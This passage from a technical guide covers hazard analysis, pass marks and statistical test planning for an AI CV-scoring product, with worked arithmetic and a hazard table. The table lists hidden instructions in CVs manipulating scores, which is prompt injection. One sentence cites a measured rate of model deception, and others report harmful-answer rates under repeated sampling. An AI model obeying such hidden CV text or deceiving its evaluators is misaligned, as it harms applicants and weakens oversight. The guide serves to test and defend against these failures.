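Finally, the team asks how each unsafe action could happen. In the case of the late edit, the product might score each application only once, when it arrives. The manager assumes that saving the new description re-ranks everyone, and the product shows no message to correct this. The product therefore scores the first 300 applicants against the old description and the other 200 against the new one.

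An FMEA that goes through the product part by part would probably miss this hazard, because no part has failed. The text is complete, the model has followed its instructions and the list is in the right order. STPA would probably miss the score reader that turns 8 out of 10 into 8 out of 100, because the diagram shows the scoring software as a single box. A careful analyst could find that fault when looking for causes, but the method doesn't direct the analyst to look for it.

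### Trying the methods on AI products

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning, at six companies. The researchers spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it. Participants liked the structure, but some said it would be hard to break the model itself down into functions, and a research scientist said that people assessing such risks cannot tell whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of how well the methods work.

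A year later, in *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a product that turns text into images. They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or released such systems. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the models into a product, and using the product to plan a film. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

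| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

The two methods found similar numbers of hazards, but not all the same ones. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethics might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them. The researchers could not know how many hazards both methods missed. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they presented the work as a proof of concept.

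The 2024 study extended STPA to three systems: the sepsis alarm, an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, and image generators for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues found that the steps still applied but needed adapting, because AI systems can be opaque, act with some autonomy and produce complex outputs. They counted losses beyond physical safety, such as privacy and creativity, and allowed for a component that controls others in one setting and is controlled in another. They also considered that safeguards can fall behind an update or a new use, a cause of failure that STPA usually leaves out. The job-scoring team should therefore treat "switch to a new model version" as a control action and ask what happens if the switch comes halfway through filling a vacancy.

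The main practical objection to STPA is that it takes a lot of work. Hong and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o do much of it for their trail chatbot. With its help they listed 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of some of them, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. However, they worked out safeguards for only three of the 50, and that step still took people's time.

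### Incidents, complaints and published research

Both methods depend on what the participants can imagine, so records of past failures help fill the gaps. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses, and AIAAIC, another public collection, also covers controversies. *RealHarm* (2025) derives ten categories of hazard from documented failures of language-model applications, on the grounds that lists based on regulations and theory can miss what goes wrong in practice.

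*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares incidents with the risks that developers and researchers write about. Developers mostly report technical problems, including bias, which account for more than half of the harms in the incident records. The topics researchers favour, such as governance and threats to human agency, account for fewer than 15% of incidents. Both groups neglect harms that depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), summarising the same work, identifies as malicious use and misinformation. This is a reason to take the hidden instructions in CVs seriously for the job-scoring product.

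A past incident helps only if someone recognises that it could happen again in a different product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a new product, comparing features such as the technology, the users and the setting, along with the wording of the descriptions. A language model acting as judge rated the tool's suggestions above those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons. That figure is weak evidence that the tool helps people find hazards, because a language model also supplied the relevance ratings used to train it. The more useful result came from 21 people who tried the tool and raised considerations it had left out, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features in response.

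Incident databases miss most wrongful rejections in hiring, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. To fill part of this gap, the developer can read court filings about similar products, such as those in the Workday case, and ask employers what applicants have complained about. Even a vague complaint ("I applied to forty jobs and heard back within minutes") can suggest a hazard worth checking.

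Published research covers some harms that nobody has complained about, but it can also make a real risk seem not to apply. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) present a system that searches the web, including scientific papers, for evidence that a given risk applies to a given product. They tested it on 200 cases based on real incidents and 120 invented cases in which the risk was meant not to apply. In one of the real incidents, the property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. The system found papers describing accurate house-price models and classified the risk as not applicable.

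The system also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that a risk with no record may be the most important one to flag. A developer can use such a search to support an item on the list, but should not delete an item because the search found nothing.

### Asking the people affected

People who may be harmed can point out consequences that engineers overlook. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) presents a procedure for collecting such views early and tests it on hiring and medical diagnosis. Its short scenarios each describe one type of bias from one stakeholder's point of view. In hiring, the stakeholders were an applicant, a marginalised group of applicants, the developer and the company. The types of bias included training data that leaves people out and use of a system in a setting it was not designed for.

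The 251 student participants first attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm. Each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per scenario from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions. The researchers then built a table for each field, with people in the rows, types of bias in the columns and the most common answers in the cells.

Participants usually chose a lost opportunity as the main harm to applicants, and 72% chose it when the developer had checked the system on unrepresentative data. For marginalised groups, they more often chose harms to dignity, such as stereotyping and demeaning treatment. They also saw harm to the company, which loses good candidates. A developer thinking only about accuracy might have left the harms to dignity off its list.

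The statistics are weak, however. The researchers tested whether the pattern of harms varied with the type of bias, and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. None of the four hiring results would have met the 5% threshold. In hiring, the strongest single link for developers was between unrepresentative data and "technology-facilitated violence". Tantalaki and colleagues say some participants chose that harm when a scenario contained no violence. Most participants were computing students. Some may have applied for jobs, but few can have experienced what a 58-year-old warehouse worker faces.

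The job-scoring developer could use the same procedure with different participants, showing a dozen scenarios to older applicants, disabled applicants and people who have recently changed careers, and asking them what would happen next. Open questions would probably be more useful than a fixed list of harms, since the aim is to find hazards the developer has not thought of.

### Lists written by language models

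A language model can produce a long list of hazards in seconds, and most of them will be plausible. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), reviewers judged 93% of the risks a model wrote to be correct. But agreement between reviewers was low, at 25% on a standard measure, so that figure is less reliable than it seems. It also doesn't account for risks the model left out, which matter more for a hazard list.

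Models also tend to flag risks that don't apply. When Tirupathi and colleagues gave the model GPT-OSS-120B statements that a risk did not apply, it still flagged the risk in 55 of the 120 cases that were supposed to have none, and it often backed its answers with invented sources. Their own system flagged only 11 of those cases, but it missed 23 of the 200 real risks, while GPT-OSS-120B missed none. False alarms are the better mistake in a first draft, since a person can delete them but can't review a hazard that isn't listed. However, a developer who has to read a thousand items will start to skim.

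It is unclear whether models find more hazards than people do. A fair comparison would give both the same product description and check each list of hazards against what later went wrong. Hong and colleagues had no list made by people alone to compare with, and Tantalaki and colleagues pooled GPT-4's answers with the students'. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested models on STPA analyses that engineers and researchers had built, and reported high accuracy. But helping to complete an analysis is probably easier than starting one from scratch.

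The developer can still use a model to help list failures, but people should write their own list first, so that the model's suggestions do not anchor them, and then ask the model what they missed. The team should also record the prompt and the model version. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and finds hazards in the tools themselves, including unlogged requests to the model and reports issued with unresolved errors.

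*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) suggests that harm-finding tools work better for developers who already care about responsible AI (RAI). A manager can partly make up for a lack of interest by requiring the hazard list before testing starts.

### Ranking the list

A team can't test everything equally, so it has to decide which hazards matter most. Teams usually score each hazard's severity and likelihood and multiply the two, and FMEA includes difficulty of detection as a third factor. In the FMEA table above, the lost columns rank well ahead of the misread scores.

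Multiplication is sound when the numbers are real measurements. The earlier formula P = P1 × P2 works because both terms are probabilities. Scores from 1 to 10 are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying such scores can therefore rank the failures differently depending on how the team numbered the scale.

Suppose severity has five levels, numbered 1 to 5. Hazard A has severity 2 and likelihood 5, and hazard B has severity 4 and likelihood 2. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 8, so A ranks first. Now number the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order. A still scores 2 × 5 = 10, but B now scores 8 × 2 = 16 and ranks first, although neither hazard has changed.

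Multiplying severity by likelihood also compounds the errors in each score. If a team gives a hazard 5 for severity and 5 for likelihood, and each score could be off by two, the product could be anything from 9 to 49.

Likelihood is usually the less reliable of the two scores because the product has no track record yet. Asking a language model to estimate it may not help much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a model's probability estimates for ransomware attacks were within 6% of human experts' on average. But the experts were estimating too, so the agreement does not show that either set of estimates was accurate.

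The team should score each failure's likelihood for the most exposed group as well as for applicants overall. Losing a column may be rare across all applications but almost certain for people who send scanned two-column CVs.

A simpler approach is to sort hazards by severity first and use likelihood only to order those of similar severity. Every severe hazard then gets at least one test, however unlikely it seems. When nobody knows the likelihood, the team should write "unknown" instead of guessing a middle score, and test that hazard early.

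### The hazard table for the job-scoring product

The table below uses three levels of severity. "High" means that many applicants, or a particular group, could unfairly lose interviews. "Medium" means that individual applicants could, and "low" means delay or extra work. This short version includes no low-severity hazards. The likelihoods are judgements made before testing, and the developer will add rows when red teaming or real use reveals new hazards.

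| No. | Hazard | Found through | Severity | Likelihood | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Text extraction drops part of a CV | FMEA | High | Likely | Whole product, with real uploads |
| H2 | Equally qualified applicants get different scores because of sex, age or ethnicity | Research, complaints | High | Unknown | Scores by group |
| H3 | Scores strengthen an existing prejudice about who suits a job | Research, affected people | High | Unknown | Results compared with past hiring |
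| H4 | Recruiters treat the score as final | List of misuses | High | Likely | Whole product, with recruiters |
| H5 | The job description changes after scoring starts | STPA | High | Possible | Whole product |
| H6 | The model changes during a vacancy | STPA | High | Possible | Component, before and after the change |
| H7 | The same application gets different scores | FMEA | Medium | Likely | Component, with repeated runs |
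| H8 | The product misreads the model's score | FMEA | Medium | Rare | Component, with unusual outputs |
| H9 | Hidden text in a CV manipulates the score | List of misuses, incidents | Medium | Unknown | Component and whole product |

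## Setting pass marks and deciding how many tests to run

A *pass mark* is a measured threshold that a component or product must meet before release. To set one for a failure such as "text extraction drops part of a CV", the developer must decide what counts as a dropped part, how often it may happen and how much evidence is enough. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, while working out how many tests it requires is mostly arithmetic that depends on assumptions that are easy to violate.

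### Turning a hazard into a number

For hazard H1, the lost text, the developer might write, "In a random sample of real uploads, the extracted text omits a job, a qualification or a date in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications, with 95% confidence." This pass mark specifies what testers count, where the cases come from, how many failures are tolerable and how sure the developer must be.

The definition of failure matters as much as the number. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with 9,000 outputs per model across 90 prompts. The ratios between the models' failure rates changed with the definition, because the broader definitions also counted gibberish or answers to prompts the model should have refused.

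Some hazards can be tested without statistics. Ordinary code determines whether the product rescores everyone after a manager edits the job description (H5), so the pass mark is that it always does, and a conventional software test can check this.

The AI Act will require developers of hiring software to set their thresholds before testing, and there are good reasons to do so anyway. Suppose that a week before launch, the extraction software drops text from four CVs in the sample, and someone argues that two of the scans were barely legible and shouldn't count. They may be right, but nobody will check the thousands of successes as closely for cases that shouldn't count either.

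Retesting causes a similar problem. A product that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test described below by luck. If the team runs the test ten times with fresh samples and keeps the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. Retesting after a real fix is legitimate, but the team needs new cases because the fix was made to handle the old ones.

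### Choosing the threshold

One option is to require the product to do at least as well as people do now. Driverless cars are the most developed example. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless miles by the taxi company Waymo with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. It reported that Waymo's cars were involved in crashes at a 68% lower rate.

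Such a comparison is fair only if both sides count the same kinds of events. Waymo cites government estimates that people don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes, whereas driverless car companies have to report even minor contact that causes damage. IIHS therefore examined 736 crashes from several companies and counted only the 22% that people would probably have reported to the police.

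The human standard also varies by place and over time. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a self-driving car with a rate of 4 would have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but more in Phoenix. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND.

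Hiring has no equivalent of crash statistics, since nobody records the good applicants whom recruiters overlook. The developer would have to give several recruiters the same CVs and measure how often each one misses a strong candidate. A tired recruiter with 300 CVs to read may be an easy standard for the product to meet. Recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may do well at the next, but a product used by many employers can repeat the same mistake at all of them.

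Another option is to compare the product with the best available alternative. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 86% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features. The stricter comparison made little difference there, but it could make a large one for the job-scoring product. If a rival extraction program loses text from 1 CV in 5,000, the developer will find it hard to defend losing text from 1 in 1,000.

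The developer can also start from an absolute limit on harm. At one million applications a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 affects 1,000 people, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 affects 100. If the company is unwilling to defend 1,000 incomplete CVs a year, a pass mark of 1 in 1,000 is too lenient, even if recruiters fail more often.

The risks allowed under limits on single hazards also add up. Nine hazards that each affect a different 1 in 1,000 applications would together affect 9,000 a year. CEN's draft risk management standard therefore has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual remaining risks and for the overall remaining risk. Somebody then has to accept or refuse the overall remaining risk before launch.

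A very strict limit can do harm by delaying a product that is better than what people have now. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing driverless cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This argument is weaker for hiring software, because it is much less clear that the existing process does comparable damage. For the job-scoring product, it is best to treat human performance as a minimum and use the absolute limit to set the pass mark.

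### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the product fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The chance that a single test is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the developer wants a product at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

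(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. It takes 2,995 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

If the plan allows one failure, the developer has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

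(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the number of tests rises from about 3,000 to about 4,740. The table applies both calculations to three of the hazards, using invented pass marks.

| Hazard | What counts as a failure | Failure rate must be below | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H7 | Two scores for the same application differ by more than 5 points | 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
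| H1 | Extracted text omits a job, qualification or date | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| H8 | The product records a different score from the one the model gave | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |

H8 has the strictest pass mark because a program can check the recorded scores with almost no effort. For H1, a person has to compare each upload with the extracted text. At two minutes each, 3,000 comparisons take 100 hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours. The time needed for testing limits what the developer can demonstrate, but it doesn't make lost interviews more acceptable.

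Requiring zero failures can reject good products. A product that fails once in 10,000 applications has one-tenth of the failure rate H1 allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. With 4,740 tests and one failure allowed, its chance of being rejected falls to about 8%. The developer has to choose between the two plans before testing starts, because switching partway makes it easier for a bad product to pass. If the developer runs 3,000 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,740, a product right at H1's limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

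Passing every test sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to just under 1 in 1,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model showed no instance of a certain kind of deception in 2,800 runs. By the same arithmetic, the model's rate of that deception could have been as high as 1 in 935.

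When tests do produce failures, the developer can calculate a *confidence interval*, a range made by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. Three failures in 3,000 tests suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the interval runs from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. With more than about 30 failures, Kalra and Paddock use a simple approximation. They take the number of failures, add and subtract 1.96 times its square root, and divide both results by the number of tests. For 100 failures in 2,000 tests, that gives (100 ± 19.6) / 2,000, or about 4% to 6%. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which requires many tests when failures are rare. Comparing failure rates between groups of applicants needs a different calculation, which a later section covers.

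### When the tests are not what they seem

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that the cases resemble real use and that whoever judges the results is right.

Near-duplicate cases break the first assumption. A team that needs 3,000 CVs might take 100 real ones and have a language model write 30 versions of each. If all 30 versions of a CV always succeed or fail together, the team has in effect run only 100 tests, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Usually the results agree only partly. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of versions of each CV, and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 194 independent ones.

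Variants are still useful because small changes in wording can have large effects. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Repeating the same request tests how much the model's output varies at random. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test plan for the job-scoring product therefore needs many different applications and repeated runs on some of them.

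Test cases chosen for convenience can miss failures entirely. Suppose 10% of real applications are scans, and the software drops text from 2% of those scans. The overall failure rate is 0.2%, or 2,000 applications a year. If the team tests 3,000 clean text files because they were already on the server, it will probably see no failures, and the formula will appear to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 when the real failure rate is twice that. A random sample of real uploads avoids this problem. The team can also test scans separately, but it then needs about 3,000 scans to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for them alone.

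### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

Reading thousands of outputs is slow, so developers often use a *grader*, a second language model that labels each output as a success or a failure. The grader will miss some failures and raise some false alarms. If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct for them. Let s be the share of real failures the grader catches, f the share of good outputs it wrongly flags, and p the true failure rate. The share of outputs it flags, q, is then:

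q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Rearranging gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader flags 150 of 10,000 outputs, so the flagged rate, q, is 1.5%. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, the corrected failure rate is (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.63%. That is about 63 real failures, of which the grader caught about 51 and missed about 12. The other 99 flags were false alarms.

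When failures are rare, a small error in the grader's assumed false-positive rate can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the grader wrongly flags 1.4% of good outputs instead of 1%, the same 150 flags imply a failure rate of only 0.13%. The developer can avoid most of this problem by having people read all 150 flagged outputs, which is manageable. They still won't find the failures that the grader missed, because nobody reads the outputs it approved.

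A test run with no recorded failures is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some. If the grader catches 80% of failures, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is recorded as 0.8 in 1,000 on average, so the developer needs 3,744 clean tests instead of 2,995. The 80% is also an estimate. If testers plant 100 known failures and the grader catches 80, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 71%, which raises the number of tests to about 4,220. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, perhaps because it is the same model that produced the output, more tests will not help, and people have to read a random sample of the outputs it approved.

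### Harms too rare to test for

Because the number of tests needed is about 3/p, a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many tests. Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

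That is the best case because it assumes that no one dies. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies.

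Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's best case. The company says this is still too little to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths. The miles also cover many versions of the software and were all driven after release. But Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Those crashes are more common than deaths alone, and a large difference takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% difference in RAND's example. RAND's calculation is therefore discouraging mainly for harms that are very rare, or for products only slightly better than what they replace.

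Software is cheaper to test than cars, but the same limit applies. To show that a severe failure affects fewer than 1 in 10 million applications, the job-scoring developer would need 30 million tests without that failure, which is thirty years of applications.

A developer can sometimes support a stronger claim by adding a safeguard and testing it separately. Suppose the developer has shown that its extraction software drops text from fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications. It then adds a check that compares each scanned page with the extracted text and alerts a person when something is missing. To show that the check misses fewer than 1 in 10 dropped passages, the developer needs to test it on 29 of them and find that it catches every one. Together, the two results suggest that fewer than 1 in 10,000 applications reach the model with text missing and no alert, after about 3,000 tests instead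 of 30,000. Confidence in the combined claim is somewhat lower because either result could be wrong. The 29 cases also have to resemble those that occur in use. If the check often fails on the same faint scans as the extraction software, the real rate will be higher.

### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn that behaviour nobody sees during development is likely to become prominent once huge numbers of people use a model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such failures before they occur.

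In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the *elicitation probability* of every request in a small test set, which is the chance that the request causes a failure in a single run. A request that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one in 1 run out of 10,000. The researchers then take the ten highest probabilities and extend the trend to a larger number of requests.

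In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of requests moves the exponent of the highest failure probability closer to zero by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests causes a failure with probability 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero. If it does so again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will cause a failure with probability 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 with probability about 1 in 60.

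The researchers tested this forecasting method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their misuse settings, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast within a factor of ten is useful as an early warning, but too rough to prove that a product meets a pass mark.

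The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. For the job-scoring product, it could use a test of 1,000 hidden instructions in CVs (H9) to estimate how well the most effective of 100,000 would work. But applicants do not choose their tricks at random, and they will share any that work. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how requests change over time, and that their tests covered increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of requests.

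Work published in 2026 mostly estimates how often a model fails on a given request. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it fails more often, collect the failures, and weight each one down in proportion to how much likelier the alteration made it. For example, if a harmful answer occurs 1 time in 10,000 in the original model and 1 time in 10 in the altered one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty occurrences in 500 samples then give an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

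An estimate based on an altered model can go badly wrong if that model rarely produces some of the original's failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that those failures receive enormous weights when they do appear, which makes the estimate unstable even though the altered model fails often. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

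Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that extra training has made rare. In their main example, they trained a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking timing information, and a failure is code that uses an ordinary comparison. They reverse the effect of the training, and continue further in that direction, until the failure is common enough to count. They then measure how quickly its rate changes and extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured values. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

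An underestimate of how often a model fails can hide a real failure, while an overestimate wastes effort on a false alarm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes scoring estimation methods in a way that can penalise underestimates more heavily. A developer using one of these methods to decide on a release should ask how often its estimates have been too low, as well as how close they come on average.

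Most of these techniques need access to the model's internal activity or to the probabilities it assigns to every possible next piece of text. The supplier has that access, but a developer who buys a hosted model usually doesn't. The developer can ask the supplier for estimates, but the supplier would need the developer's own prompt and realistic applications to make them relevant. Jones and colleagues' method can also work from repeated outputs alone, but running each of 1,000 applications 100 times takes 100,000 requests. None of these methods would find the lost columns, because that fault lies outside the model.

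## Testing the AI component on its own

To test the AI component of the job-scoring product, the developer runs the supplier's model with its release prompt and settings on CV text that testers have already checked by eye. Without that check, an error caused by a column missing from the text could look like the model's mistake.

### Held-out data

The basic test uses *held-out data*, meaning examples that nobody used to build the component. The job-scoring developer did not train the model, but it developed the prompt by trying versions on real applications, so those applications no longer count as held out. Testers often summarise the result as the area under the curve (AUC). For this product, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

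Test scores come out too high when a component is built using information from the test data or information that nobody would have in real use. Engineers call this *data leakage*. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews covering 329 flawed papers in 17 scientific fields, and every review reported leakage. By mid-2024 the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

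Some kinds of leakage affect test scores far more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) ran the same analyses with and without each mistake on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the numbers using the whole dataset, a mistake that textbooks warn about, changed the AUC by 0.005 at most. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average, and picking the best-scoring of ten random starting points raised it by 0.045. Copies of test examples in the training data could add more than 0.07 in extreme cases. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also found that duplicates mattered and rescaling had little effect, though it used only eight datasets.

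Both studies used tables of data, and Roth leaves open whether the effect sizes carry over to text. But choosing the version with the best test score inflates the result for any kind of component. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts on the same 200 applications, and each prompt is truly right 80% of the time. Chance alone would give the measured accuracies a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 1.87 standard deviations too high on average, so it would look about 85% accurate. The real inflation would be smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same applications. With 2,000 applications, the best prompt would look just under 82% accurate. To avoid this inflation, the developer can choose the prompt on one set of applications and measure its accuracy once on another. If one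 person applied for three vacancies, all three applications should go in the same set.

### Test sets the model has already seen

A developer that buys its model also faces the risk that the supplier may have trained it on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a question from a public benchmark, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original.

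When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, that model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. This correction is rough because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them, and it may have seen other items that it did not reproduce.

Testers can also check a model by slightly changing familiar questions. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 percentage points lower than on the originals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

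A public test can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. Every leading model the company tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Engineers also audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct answers.

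Public collections of CVs carry the same risk. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, writes that one of the main obstacles to checking such software from outside is the shortage of CVs that have a known correct ranking and that no model has trained on. The job-scoring developer has an advantage over outsiders because its customers hold recent applications that were never public. To use them, it needs a lawful basis and a contract that forbids the supplier to train on any data the developer sends.

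### Data from a new site

Held-out data from the same source as the development data share the patterns particular to that source. If every job application in the test set comes from the three employers that helped develop the product, the test cannot show how well the component will work for a fourth. *External validation* tests the component on data from a source that played no part in development.

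The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sold the model and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were right.

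The change of hospital only partly explained the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave further reasons in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and timed the onset of sepsis by when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored any score that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a less useful question. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could "predict" what a doctor already suspected. This is close to leakage, because the information arrives too late to help anyone.

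Testing at one new site is not enough either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same Epic model produced AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

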